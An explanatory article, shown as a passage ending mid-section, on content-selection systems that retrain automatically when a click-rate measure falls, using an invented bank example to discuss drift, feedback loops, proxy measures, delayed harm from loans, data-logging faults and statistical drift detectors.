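# Automated content-selection systems that retrain when performance drops: drift, feedback loops and monitoring

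## How a system that chooses content and retrains itself works

A content-selection system is software that uses a model to choose which messages, offers or items each customer sees. Online shops use such systems to fill a home page, and banks use them to pick the offer at the top of an app. The model is a statistical formula that engineers fit to records of what customers did. It goes out of date as customers and their circumstances change, so companies retrain it, which means fitting it again on newer data and replacing the version in use. Many companies also automate retraining. A program computes a measure of performance, such as the share of messages that customers click, and starts retraining when that measure falls below a set level. However, most of the newer data consist of customers' reactions to the system's own earlier choices, so an error in those choices can pass into the next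 model while the measure stays above the set level.

In an invented example, a bank has 1,000,000 customers. Its app shows each customer one message a day, which a model picks from a stock of 20. One message advertises a savings plan, another travel insurance, another an instalment loan. On average, customers click 4.0% of the messages they see, or 40,000 a day. Retraining starts when the click rate over the last seven days falls below 3.6%, which means fewer than 252,000 clicks in a week instead of the usual 280,000. One customer in ten, or 100,000 people, is short of money. The loan message can seriously harm these customers, since some of them will take a loan they cannot repay. The bank sees missed payments only after 90 days.

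### Once round the cycle

The cycle begins with the bank's data on each customer's age, balance, salary dates and earlier clicks. From this data, the model predicts the probability that the customer would click each message in the stock today, which makes 20 million predictions a day for the whole bank. A rule then chooses a message, in the simplest case the one with the highest probability. The bank can add conditions. For example, it can withhold the loan message from anyone who is behind on a payment, or have the app pick a small share of messages at random to learn how people react to messages the rule would not have chosen.

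The app displays the message, and the customer either clicks or doesn't. A log records the inputs, the message and the reaction. It grows by a million rows a day, one for each customer. Each row covers only the message that the customer saw, so the log has no data on how she would have reacted to the other 19.

Software computes the measured result, here the seven-day click rate, from the log. The trigger, the rule that starts retraining, compares this rate with the performance threshold of 3.6%. According to Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide for engineers who run models in daily use, once a trigger has fired, software should first check the new data and stop if they have the wrong form, for example because an expected input is missing. It should then fit the new model, test it on data not used for fitting, and compare it with the model in use. The guide also recommends checking the model on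 separate groups of customers, since a model can be more accurate overall while its accuracy varies widely between regions.

In the last step, release, the new model replaces the old one. Google Cloud's scheme first tests the new model on live traffic. After release, the system logs the new model's choices and uses that log for the next retraining.

### Choosing, retraining and releasing

The cycle contains three kinds of automation that people often confuse. With automatic choosing, no person approves a message before the customer sees it; the bank has little alternative when it sends a million messages a day. With automatic retraining, software both starts and runs the training of a new model. With automatic release, the new model replaces the old one without anyone's approval.

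A company can have the first without the other two. Google Cloud describes this as common among businesses new to machine learning. The model serves predictions to customers, but data scientists retrain it by hand and deploy a new version only a couple of times a year.

Retraining a model and releasing it can also be separate steps, as in Amazon Personalize, a content-selection service that AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells to other companies. According to AWS's *Maintaining recommendation relevance*, the service trains a new version of a company's custom model every seven days unless the company changes the setting. AWS's *CampaignConfig* describes a separate setting that deploys new versions automatically. It is off by default, so someone at the company has to deploy each new version by hand unless the company turns it on. Amazon Personalize also offers ready-made recommenders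 for common purposes. AWS retrains their models every seven days and replaces the old ones when retraining is complete, without anyone at the company having to deploy the new ones.

A step called "approval" may or may not require a person's decision. In SageMaker, AWS's general tool for building models, a new model can wait with the status "PendingManualApproval", and changing the status to "Approved" can start its deployment, according to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*. A person can make that change, but a company can also build an automatic evaluation into the process.

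Personalize retrains on a schedule, whereas the invented bank retrains when a result falls. Current tools support this second approach as a standard feature. Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production*, part of its Azure Machine Learning manual, explains how a company can connect its monitors to software that retrains and redeploys the model when they detect drift. Google Cloud lists five possible triggers for retraining: a schedule, a request by a member of staff, the arrival of new data, a noticeable loss of performance and a change in the data's distribution. Glerean wrote *Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data*, a training book, for the European Data Protection Board. In the chapter *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, he names SageMaker and MLflow as tools in which monitoring events can start retraining, and he urges extra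 care with fully automatic retraining and deployment where personal data are involved.

A company still has to deliberately set up the full chain from threshold to release. When a result crosses its threshold in Microsoft's service, the default response is only to email the person who set up the monitor.

### Drift

Drift is change that makes a model go out of date. Data drift is a change in the inputs the model receives. For example, if the bank wins a contract with a university and thousands of students open accounts, the average customer becomes younger and has a lower balance, but students with a given balance still click as they did before. Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to the outcome the model predicts. For example, when interest rates rise, customers who ignored the savings message in spring start clicking it, although their ages and balances are the same. Self-induced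 drift comes from the system's own earlier choices. For example, after the app shows a customer the loan message on twenty mornings in a row, she stops looking at it.

A little notation makes the difference between data drift and concept drift exact. Let X stand for the inputs, which are the customer's details together with the message on display, and Y for the outcome, a click or no click. The log of any period follows a joint distribution that splits into two factors:

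P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

Here P(X) describes how common each combination of customer and message is, and P(Y | X) is the probability of a click for that combination. Drift is a change in P(X, Y) between two periods. Data drift is a change in P(X), and concept drift is a change in P(Y | X). After pure data drift, the model's predictions may still be right for every customer even though the average click rate falls because new customers click less. After concept drift, the predictions are wrong, and correcting them requires newer data.

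Terminology varies between sources. AWS's *MLPERF06-BP04 Monitor, detect, and handle model performance degradation* defines data drift and concept drift as above. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) gives "virtual drift" and "real drift" as other names for these. Google Cloud, however, uses "concept drift" for changes in the distribution of the inputs, which AWS would call data drift.

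Sources also disagree about whether regular patterns count as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines drift as an unforeseeable change, which excludes hotter summers and cooler winters. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) count repeating changes as one kind of drift, such as the difference between weekday and weekend travel. Under either definition, the bank's seven-day rate evens out weekends but not a monthly payday or the weeks before Christmas. A trigger with a fixed threshold will treat a dip at those times like any other.

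The term "self-induced drift" refers to a cause, so it isn't a third factor in the formula alongside the other two. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, objects that most definitions consider only whether P(X, Y) has changed, not which part of the process behind the data changed, and proposes classifying drift by its causal origin. Gower-Winter and colleagues draw one such distinction, calling drift "performative" when a model's predictions cause it and "intrinsic" when something else does. Performative drift is another name for self-induced drift, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that it can take either statistical form. The bank could see both. Customers who accept the loan have different balances next month, which changes the inputs. Customers who are tired of the loan message react differently to it, which changes the relation between inputs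 and clicks.

The cause of a drop in performance matters for a system that retrains itself, but Gower-Winter and colleagues note that ordinary drift detectors cannot identify it. Retraining makes sense if clicks on the loan message fall because interest rates have moved. But if they fall because the app has repeated the message too often, a model retrained on those weeks will treat the message as unpopular, unless its inputs include how many times each customer has already seen it.

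### Proxy measures and feedback loops

The bank presumably wants to know whether a message helped the customer, but within seconds it can record only whether the customer clicked. A click is a proxy measure, something easy to record that stands in for what matters. It is a poor proxy for the loan message, because a customer who clicks, borrows and then misses payments counts as a success for three months. Engineers use the term "label delay" for the time between making a choice and learning its true outcome.

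Current monitoring tools do not close this gap on their own. Microsoft tells its customers that they cannot monitor a model's performance without ground truth (data on what actually happened) and that they are responsible for collecting it. Its ready-made monitors track only the inputs, the predictions and the quality of the data. The bank has ground truth on whether a customer clicks, so its performance monitor will work as designed, but for 90 days it has no ground truth on whether she can repay.

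In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants named two traps in choosing what to measure. One is Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The other is the streetlight effect, which means searching where data are at hand rather than where the answer is likely to be. Both descriptions fit a bank that uses clicks to guide its choice of content. The workshops dealt mainly with generative AI and collected opinions, so they show what worries practitioners but not how often either trap does damage.

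A feedback loop occurs when a model's choices shape the data used to train its successor. Gower-Winter and colleagues distinguish two directions. A prediction can make similar cases more common in later data, which is a self-fulfilling loop, or rarer, which is a self-defeating loop, as when fraudsters change their methods to escape a fraud detector. A prediction can start either loop whether or not it is correct. Suppose the bank's model predicts, on little evidence, that people short of money like the loan message. The app shows it to them day after day, some of them click, and the log fills with those clicks. The log contains few rows in which they saw the savings message, so the next model has little evidence that could correct the original prediction.

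### Why companies automate retraining, and how it fails

Companies accept these complications because models go stale and people are slow to notice. Google Cloud gives the example of an app that recommends fashion, which has to keep up with the latest trends and products. According to *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, part of SE-ML's catalogue of engineering practices, drift without an automatic loop goes unaddressed until someone steps in, often too late to prevent the resulting loss. AWS advises against relying solely on periodic manual checks and recommends a pipeline that retrains the model when performance degrades. AWS sells such pipelines, but participants in the NIST workshops, many of whom do not, also asked how to tell when a model has become stale.

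An automatic loop can go wrong in three ways. First, the trigger can fire for a bad reason. Suppose a fault stops the bank's app from recording clicks for one day while it continues to display messages. The log then holds 240,000 clicks for the week instead of 280,000, the seven-day rate drops to 3.4%, and retraining starts, although neither the customers nor the quality of the model has changed. The new training data include a million rows with no recorded clicks. Google Cloud's check on the form of the data may well let them through, because zero is a valid entry in the click column. Under the same guide, a large shift in the values is a reason to go ahead and retrain.

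The trigger can also fail to fire when it should. If the 100,000 customers who are short of money stopped clicking altogether because they found every message useless, and the other 900,000 went on clicking at 4.0%, the bank would still record 36,000 clicks a day. That is a rate of exactly 3.6%, and the trigger fires only below 3.6%. The loan message causes the opposite problem, since clicks from people in trouble raise the click rate and make the system appear to be working better.

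Finally, retraining can make things worse even when a real fall in clicks triggered it. The bank's new model raises clicks again by sending the loan message to more people who are short of money. It passes the comparison with the old model because that comparison also uses clicks. If the bank retrained weekly, as Amazon Personalize does by default, it would have retrained twelve times before it saw the first missed payments.

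Glerean contrasts incremental updates, which adjust the existing model with new data, with full retraining from scratch. Incremental updates are faster but risk "catastrophic forgetting", in which new data overwrite what the model learned earlier. Full retraining takes more computing power but, according to Glerean, could avoid biases that build up over a series of updates. For the bank, it would remove only some of these biases at best, because earlier models chose nearly all the messages recorded in its log, both old and new.

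## Choosing the performance measure that triggers retraining

The invented bank retrains when its click rate falls, but it could instead set a threshold on the model's prediction error, which is the gap between predicted and actual clicks. It could also wait for later outcomes, such as complaints, cancelled accounts and missed payments, or ask customers whether the messages help them. These measures differ in speed and cost, and all are incomplete.

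| Measure | When the bank has it | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Within a day | Little, if the log also stores the predictions | Messages the app didn't show; whether a click did the customer any good |
| Click rate | Within a day | Almost nothing | Why the customer clicked, and what happened next |
| Purchases, such as loans taken | Days to weeks | Linking the log to sales records | Whether the product suits the buyer |
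| Complaints | Days to months | Staff time to read and sort them | Unhappy customers who don't complain |
| Cancellations | Months | Linking the log to account records | Customers who stay because leaving is difficult |
| Missed payments | After 90 days | Linking the log to loan records, and the harm done while waiting | Borrowers who pay on time by going without other things |
| Stated satisfaction | Days | Customers' patience, for few answers | People who don't answer; harm the customer doesn't know about yet |

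### Prediction error and selective feedback

Prediction error has one clear advantage over the click rate. After pure data drift, such as the arrival of the university's students, a trigger that uses the click rate may retrain the model unnecessarily, whereas one that uses prediction error would not.

The simplest measure compares predicted and actual totals. If the model predicts 280,000 clicks for a week and customers make 250,000, it has overestimated by 12%. However, errors in opposite directions cancel out in a total, so engineers usually calculate an error for each prediction and take the average. A common choice of error is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with a click counted as 1 and no click as 0.

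A model can have a low prediction error even when the messages are bad. If the true probability of a click is p, even a perfect prediction has an average squared error of p × (1 − p). That is 0.038 when customers click 4% of messages and 0.010 when they click 1%. So if the messages became so dull that clicks fell from 4% to 1%, and the model predicted this correctly, its error would fall.

Prediction error also suffers from selective feedback: of the model's 20 million daily predictions, the bank can check only the million for messages that the app showed. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of more than 180 papers, set out the consequence formally. In slightly simplified notation, let δ(u, i) be the error of the prediction for customer u and message i. Let U be the set of customers, I the set of messages and D the set of customer-message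 pairs in the log. Then:

True error = (1 / (|U| × |I|)) × the sum of δ(u, i) over all pairs

Measured error = (1 / |D|) × the sum of δ(u, i) over the pairs in D

The two agree on average if the log is a random sample of all pairs. The bank's log is far from random, because the app shows each customer the message with the highest predicted probability.

Suppose the model predicts that a customer who is short of money has a 9% chance of clicking the loan message and a 3% chance of clicking the savings message. The first prediction is right, but the true figure for the savings message is 12%. The app shows her the loan message every day, so the logged clicks match the 9% prediction and the bank never learns that the 3% is wrong. If the model had instead rated the savings message too highly, the app would have shown it, and the reactions of customers like her would soon have revealed the error.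 Overestimates therefore tend to be found sooner than underestimates, which can last for years.

Chen and colleagues call this problem "exposure bias" and warn against treating the lack of a click as dislike when the customer may never have seen the item. Showing some messages at random can narrow the gap between the two errors. Dividing each recorded error by the probability that the system would choose that message can also help, because it gives more weight to messages the system rarely shows. Without such steps, the measured error describes only the messages the system chose. The click rate has the same limit, since a rate of 4.0% doesn't show whether other messages would have earned 5.0%.

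### The case for clicks

Clicks are plentiful and available quickly. The bank records a million reactions a day. If it surveyed one viewer in 1,000 and one in ten replied, it would get 100 answers a day, perhaps ten of them from customers who are short of money.

Social media companies face the same choice on a larger scale, and they rely mainly on engagement, which covers clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Ziv Epstein, who studies social media feeds at MIT, says in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that they do this because engagement is easy to record. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, add that platforms have far fewer survey answers than engagement records, which makes the answers harder to predict and optimise for.

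Clicks are also informative. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, since people may not act on their stated wishes or may give the answer they think the questioner wants. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper about feeds that users design for themselves, reports that feeds that optimise engagement consistently hold attention better than chronological ones. Most critics of engagement measures want to add other signals to them, not discard them. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can help a platform keep its users.

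Clicks are an imperfect measure even of interest, because they depend partly on where an item appears. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports an experiment in which 585 people viewed versions of a simulated Reddit feed. Moving a post from the top of the feed to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of engagement by about 40%, but didn't change how people judged the post. If the bank's designers moved the daily message below the list of accounts, the click rate could easily drop below 3.6% even if nothing were wrong with the model.

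### How clicks can rise while customers are worse off

A customer may open a loan message because the loan would help her, because she is curious, or because she needs cash by Friday and hasn't thought about the repayments. The log records the same click in each case. A model that learns from clicks will therefore favour any message that attracts them, even for bad reasons. If such messages replace more useful ones, the click rate rises and customers are worse off.

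An experiment by Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, shows how large the gap can be. They trained one model to predict which news article a person would actually want to read and another to predict which article the person would ideally want to read. They then gave each of 6,488 new participants a single recommendation, from one of the two models or at random. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the two models' recommendations differed:

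| Result | Matched to actual preference | Matched to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Liked reading it (seven-point scale) | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Felt better off for reading it (seven-point scale) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (seven-point scale) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

A company that switched from the first model to the second would lose 23% of its clicks. The bank's trigger starts retraining after a fall of more than 10%, so an improvement of this kind would set it off, and the next model would probably undo the improvement.

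Participants judged one article straight after reading it, so the experiment can't show whether any benefit they felt lasted. Articles chosen by either model did better than random articles on every measure, including whether people felt better off. What people actually want is therefore some guide to what helps them, but a system shouldn't rely on it alone.

### The audit of Twitter and later work

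Milli and colleagues looked for the same gap on a live platform. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

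The differences below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers normally vary. Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 SD higher overall but its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform. A team that monitored only time spent would have seen a clear success and missed that users were barely more satisfied overall and less satisfied with the political tweets.

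As an alternative, the researchers re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents. Stated satisfaction therefore has its own bias, although the result might differ with a larger pool of tweets.

This audit captured a single moment, so it can't show what happens as an algorithm learns from its own results over months. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit also covered no advertisements, which are the closest thing on Twitter to the bank's messages. Its results make it plausible that clicks and satisfaction diverge for content that provokes strong feelings, but less plausible that they do for ordinary content.

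A later audit of the same platform, now called X, found a wider gap. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and a language model rated how strongly posts expressed each one. The researchers compared the two using rank correlations, which run from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. Posts from accounts that participants followed tended to match the participants' own values, with an average correlation of 0.302. The values that the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with participants' values, with a correlation of −0.150.

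Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the reason. Participants' likes and reposts correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies showed almost no correlation (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), possibly because people often reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers haven't tested this explanation causally, and their records of individual engagement came from only 149 people.

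X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, accepted part of the explanation. In a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he wrote that angry replies had caused people to see more such content. He said that X had since given extra weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this had sharply reduced the problem. His account of the result is not an independent measurement.

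In their audits, Milli and colleagues asked people about particular tweets, while Epstein and colleagues compared people's general values with the content of posts. Someone can value tolerance and still want to see an intolerant post, so a correlation of −0.150 doesn't mean that users disliked their feeds. Still, the finding about replies suggests that some kinds of engagement are much better proxies than others. The bank could, for example, keep separate counts of customers who open a message and read the terms and customers who close it within two seconds.

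Smaller studies have tested feeds built on stated preferences. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young adults to put together a news feed for an imagined person. Participants found their own feeds more satisfying than one that maximised engagement. However, the researchers excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common a gap between the two is. In a field study, *Compass* (2026) found that people using a feed built on their stated wishes spent a larger share of their viewing time on content they had asked to see, probably in part because their feeds contained more of it.

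### Asking customers

Surveys can capture some of what clicks miss, but the results depend on who answers. Chen and colleagues describe a study that compared ratings of items people had picked themselves with ratings of items chosen at random. People tended to rate things they liked, and were more likely to rate something if it was especially good or bad. A "rate this message" button in the bank's app would have the same problem. Asking a random sample of customers about the message they have just seen, and following up with those who don't answer, would be better.

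Asking people the same questions repeatedly shows whether their answers change. In one experiment, researchers compared three ways of ranking a social media feed over two months and surveyed participants every week (Northwestern University, 2026). A bank could survey a panel of customers in the same way.

The wording of the survey question also affects which content scores well. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, the articles that did better on clicks also scored higher on the question "how much did you like reading this article?", but the other articles scored higher on the question about being better off. The bank should therefore ask customers whether a message helped them, not whether they liked it. Even then, a customer who has just received a loan may answer positively and still be unable to repay it.

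### Why one average isn't enough

Suppose the bank's customers all click 4.0% of messages at first. The model then starts to show the loan message to the 100,000 who are short of money, and they click it at a rate of 9.0%. They make up a tenth of customers, so the overall rate becomes:

0.9 × 4.0% + 0.1 × 9.0% = 4.5%

The bank's dashboard shows an improvement of half a percentage point, all of it from people the loan could seriously harm.

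The extra clicks also hide any decline among the other 900,000 customers. Their rate can fall to 3.0% before the overall rate reaches the threshold:

0.9 × 3.0% + 0.1 × 9.0% = 3.6%

By then, the 900,000 are making 27,000 clicks a day instead of 36,000, a loss of a quarter. Without the loan clicks, the trigger would have fired once their click rate fell below about 3.56%.

If the bank calculated a separate click rate for each group and set a threshold 10% below that group's normal rate, the decline among the 900,000 would start retraining as soon as their rate fell below 3.6%. Group rates are useful even where no one is at risk, because people differ in what they want. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%.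 The bank would have to choose its groups carefully, because a small group's rate varies more by chance.

Group click rates still wouldn't reveal the harm, because customers who are short of money would have the highest click rate, which looks like success. The bank could set an alert for sudden rises as well as falls, but a rise to 9.0% could equally mean that the app had started showing these customers a message they needed. To tell the difference, the bank has to know what happened to those who borrowed. The trigger therefore needs results for separate customer groups and at least one measure of harm, such as missed payments or complaints about loans. Engineers call this a guardrail measure if it must not worsen, whatever happens to the measure they are trying to improve. If it does worsen, the bank shouldn't simply retrain the system on clicks again, because that might increase the harm.

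### The 90 days before missed payments are known

Missed payments are the bank's most direct measure of harm, but they arrive late. If one loan click in 90 leads to a loan, the 9,000 daily clicks from customers who are short of money produce 100 loans a day. The bank will have made 9,000 loans before it can tell whether the first day's borrowers have paid.

The delay also makes it easy to miscalculate the rate. After 180 days, the bank has made 18,000 loans, of which half are at least 90 days old. If 10% of borrowers miss payments, the records show 900 missed payments. Dividing 900 by all 18,000 loans gives only 5%, because the calculation treats every recent loan as repaid. The bank should divide only by the 9,000 loans that are old enough to have a known outcome. The calculated rate falls further below the true rate when lending speeds up, as it does when a new model approves more loans,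 because recent loans then make up more of the total.

While it waits, the bank could limit the damage by capping new loans to customers who are short of money at, say, ten a day until the first of these loans reach 90 days. By then it would have made 900 loans instead of 9,000. However, the cap would also exclude some people who would have repaid the loan and benefited from it.

The bank can also look for early indicators, which appear within days or weeks and tend to precede missed payments. Possible indicators in its own records include a borrower going into overdraft soon after taking the loan, failing to cover a regular bill, asking to postpone a payment or calling the complaints line.

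To find out whether an indicator works, the bank can test it on older loans whose outcomes it already knows. Suppose it examines 10,000 of them and finds the following:

| In overdraft within 14 days of the loan? | Borrowers | Later missed payments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| No | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 750 | 7.5% |

Borrowers with an early overdraft were six times as likely to miss payments, but 450 of the 750 who missed payments had no early overdraft, so its absence doesn't prove that a particular borrower is safe. Early overdrafts are more useful for estimating the rate of missed payments across many loans. If 20% of borrowers go into overdraft within 14 days under a new model, the bank can expect about 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10% to miss payments, compared with the usual 7.5%. The bank would have this estimate about two weeks after making the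 loans instead of after three months.

The estimate is reliable only while the 30% and 5% figures remain accurate. Both could change if a new model attracts a different kind of borrower or if unemployment rises. The bank should therefore record its forecast for each month's loans and compare it with the actual result once the 90 days have passed. It should also test each indicator on loans it didn't use to pick that indicator, because among dozens of candidates a few will fit the old data by luck.

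Acting on an indicator can change the outcome it predicts. If a bank's staff phone every borrower who goes into overdraft and offer easier terms, fewer of those borrowers will miss payments, and the earlier estimate that 30% of them do will be too high. To keep the estimate accurate, the bank has to record which borrowers its staff called and calculate their rate of missed payments separately.

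## Detecting drift without chasing noise

When the bank's click rate falls, its customers may have changed, or the bank may only be recording their behavior differently. Retraining can help if the customers have changed, but if only the recording has changed, it fits the model to a mistake. The bank should therefore rule out ordinary explanations before it looks for drift.

| Explanation | Example | Check |
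|---|---|---|
| Broken logging | An app update stops recording clicks on one message | Compare logged clicks with visits to the page that the message opens |
| Changed definition | The bank starts to count a click only if the page stays open for two seconds | Recalculate last month's rate under the new definition |
| Missing field | A link between two databases fails, and every salary date becomes blank | Count blanks and zeros in each field every day |
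| Promotion | A two-week prize draw raises clicks, which fall back when it ends | Keep a calendar of promotions and leave those weeks out of comparisons |
| Season | Clicks dip before payday or at Christmas | Compare with the same point in earlier months or years |

Missing data can look like a change in customer behaviour. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Activity counts fall when users listen less, and more of those users leave. The counts also fall when the software fails to match users with their listening records and fills in zeros, even though nobody's habits have changed. A real drop in listening may call for retraining, but a matching failure calls for repairing the database.

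Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google were early to treat data errors as a separate problem. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), they warned that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from better algorithms. One of their techniques checks each row against a schema, which lists the type and permitted range of every field. This check would catch a negative age, but it would miss an incorrect zero if zero is within the permitted range.

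*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that schema checks at Meta were necessary but missed many faults. Meta's engineers had also set alerts for any field in which the share of filled-in values dropped by more than 30%, but so many of these alerts were false that the engineers silenced them and eventually gave up the method. Shankar and colleagues built a system that summarises each day's data and compares it with the summaries of individual earlier days, which lets it allow for weekends. The system also groups fields that tend to move together and raises an alert only when a whole group looks unusual.

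The test used two Instagram datasets, each with at least 20,000 fields. The system's precision, the share of alerts that pointed to a real loss of performance, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. In one case, engineers had searched for several days for the cause of a drop in performance. The system's most unusual group contained many audio fields, which pointed to a fault with sound. Each dataset covered about a month of summer 2022, so the test didn't include Christmas or Black Friday.

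Companies can now use existing tools for such checks. The literature review *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025) lists TensorFlow Data Validation and Deequ among them, and recommends treating errors in data as seriously as errors in code.

### How a logging fault puts a worse model into use

Suppose 300,000 of the bank's customers see the savings message each day and click it 4.0% of the time. They would click their next-best message 3.0% of the time. An app update then stops the log from recording clicks on the savings message.

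1. The log loses 12,000 clicks a day. After three days it holds 244,000 clicks for the week, the seven-day rate is 3.5% and the trigger fires.
2. Software fits a new model on that week's data. Over four days of correct records and three days of zeros, the savings message has an average click rate of 2.3%, so the new model ranks it below the next-best message.
3. Software tests the new model on rows it set aside from the same week. Those rows contain the same fault, so the new model's prediction of 2.3% looks accurate and the old model's 4.0% looks too high. The new model passes.
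4. The app now shows the 300,000 customers their next-best message. They click 9,000 times a day instead of 12,000.
5. Recorded clicks rise from 28,000 to 37,000 a day. The dashboard shows a recovery, although real clicks have fallen from 40,000 to 37,000.

Once the faulty days drop out of the seven-day window, the rate settles at 3.7%, above the threshold. An engineer may have repaired the log by then, but the app now rarely shows the savings message, so the bank collects little data that could correct the mistake.

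Shankar and colleagues describe the same weakness in real systems. Engineers often take longer to find and fix a bug than the interval between retrainings, and a retrained model can pass its test because the test data probably contain the same fault. The bank could block retraining until the checks in the table above have passed, but if it blocks too often, the model in use goes stale, so the checks need a low rate of false alarms.

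### Detectors that need only inputs

If the ordinary explanations fail, the bank can use drift detectors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, divides them into methods that compare distributions of data and methods that track a model's errors. Only the second kind needs outcomes, such as clicks.

| Detector | Needs outcomes? | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
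| Population stability index | No | Shares of customers in a set of bands | Concept drift; changes within a band |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | No | The full distribution of one numerical input | Concept drift; changes in how inputs combine |
| Page–Hinkley | Yes | Each result with the average so far | Slow changes that pull the average along |
| DDM | Yes | The error rate so far with its lowest level | Recent changes after a long good record |
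| ADWIN | Yes | Older and newer results | Small changes in small groups |

The population stability index (PSI) works with bands, such as low, middle and high balances. Let p be a band's earlier share of customers and q its current share. Then:

PSI = the sum over all bands of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the shares of customers with low, middle and high balances change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%:

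| Band | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) | 0.022 |
| Middle | (0.30 − 0.30) × ln(0.30 / 0.30) | 0 |
| High | (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) | 0.041 |
| PSI | | 0.063 |

By custom, analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. The bank would therefore ignore this shift, although it has 100,000 fewer customers with low balances than before. The custom comes from credit scoring, where lenders use the index to check whether new applicants resemble the people on whose records they built a scoring formula. It is a rule of thumb, and it takes no account of the number of bands or customers. Even if nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of about:

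(number of bands − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. With ten bands and 100 customers in each sample, this is 0.18, so a warning level of 0.1 would usually raise a false alarm. With a million customers in each sample, it is about 0.00002, and even a PSI of 0.01 would reflect a real change.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bands. For every possible balance x, it takes the share of customers with that balance or less, F(x) in the earlier sample and G(x) in the current one, and finds the largest gap:

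D = the largest value of |F(x) − G(x)|

With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test reports a change when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). In the example above, the share of customers with low balances fell from 50% to 40%, so D is at least 0.10. With two samples of a million customers, the limit is 0.002, so the test raises an alarm even though the PSI did not. With two samples of 100, the limit is 0.19, and a gap of 0.10 would go unreported. The test shows whether a change is larger than chance would explain, so a company with a million customers can get alarms for many changes too small to matter.

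### Detectors that need outcomes

Page–Hinkley adds up small deviations until the total passes a limit. Let x be a result that rises when performance gets worse, such as the model's error, and let t count the results so far:

m(t) = the sum over i = 1 to t of (x(i) − average of x up to i − δ)

Alarm if m(t) − the lowest m so far > λ

The engineer chooses δ, the deviation to tolerate, and λ, the limit. Suppose the bank measures how far each day's click rate falls below the normal 4.0%, tolerates 0.1 percentage points and sets the limit at 0.9. If the rate drops to 3.7%, the total grows by about 0.2 a day and passes the limit on the fifth day. The bank's own trigger would never fire, because 3.7% is above its threshold.

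DDM, short for Drift Detection Method, counts right and wrong predictions. Let p be the share of wrong predictions so far and i the number of predictions. The standard error of p is s = √(p × (1 − p) / i). DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest, and compares later values with them:

Warning if p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

Drift if p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) calculates a model's error rate, p, over every prediction since the start, so a long period of good performance delays the alarm. If the error rate jumps from 20% to 30% after 1,000 predictions, DDM typically needs about 360 more predictions to report drift. If the same jump comes after 100,000 predictions, it needs about 2,600 more.

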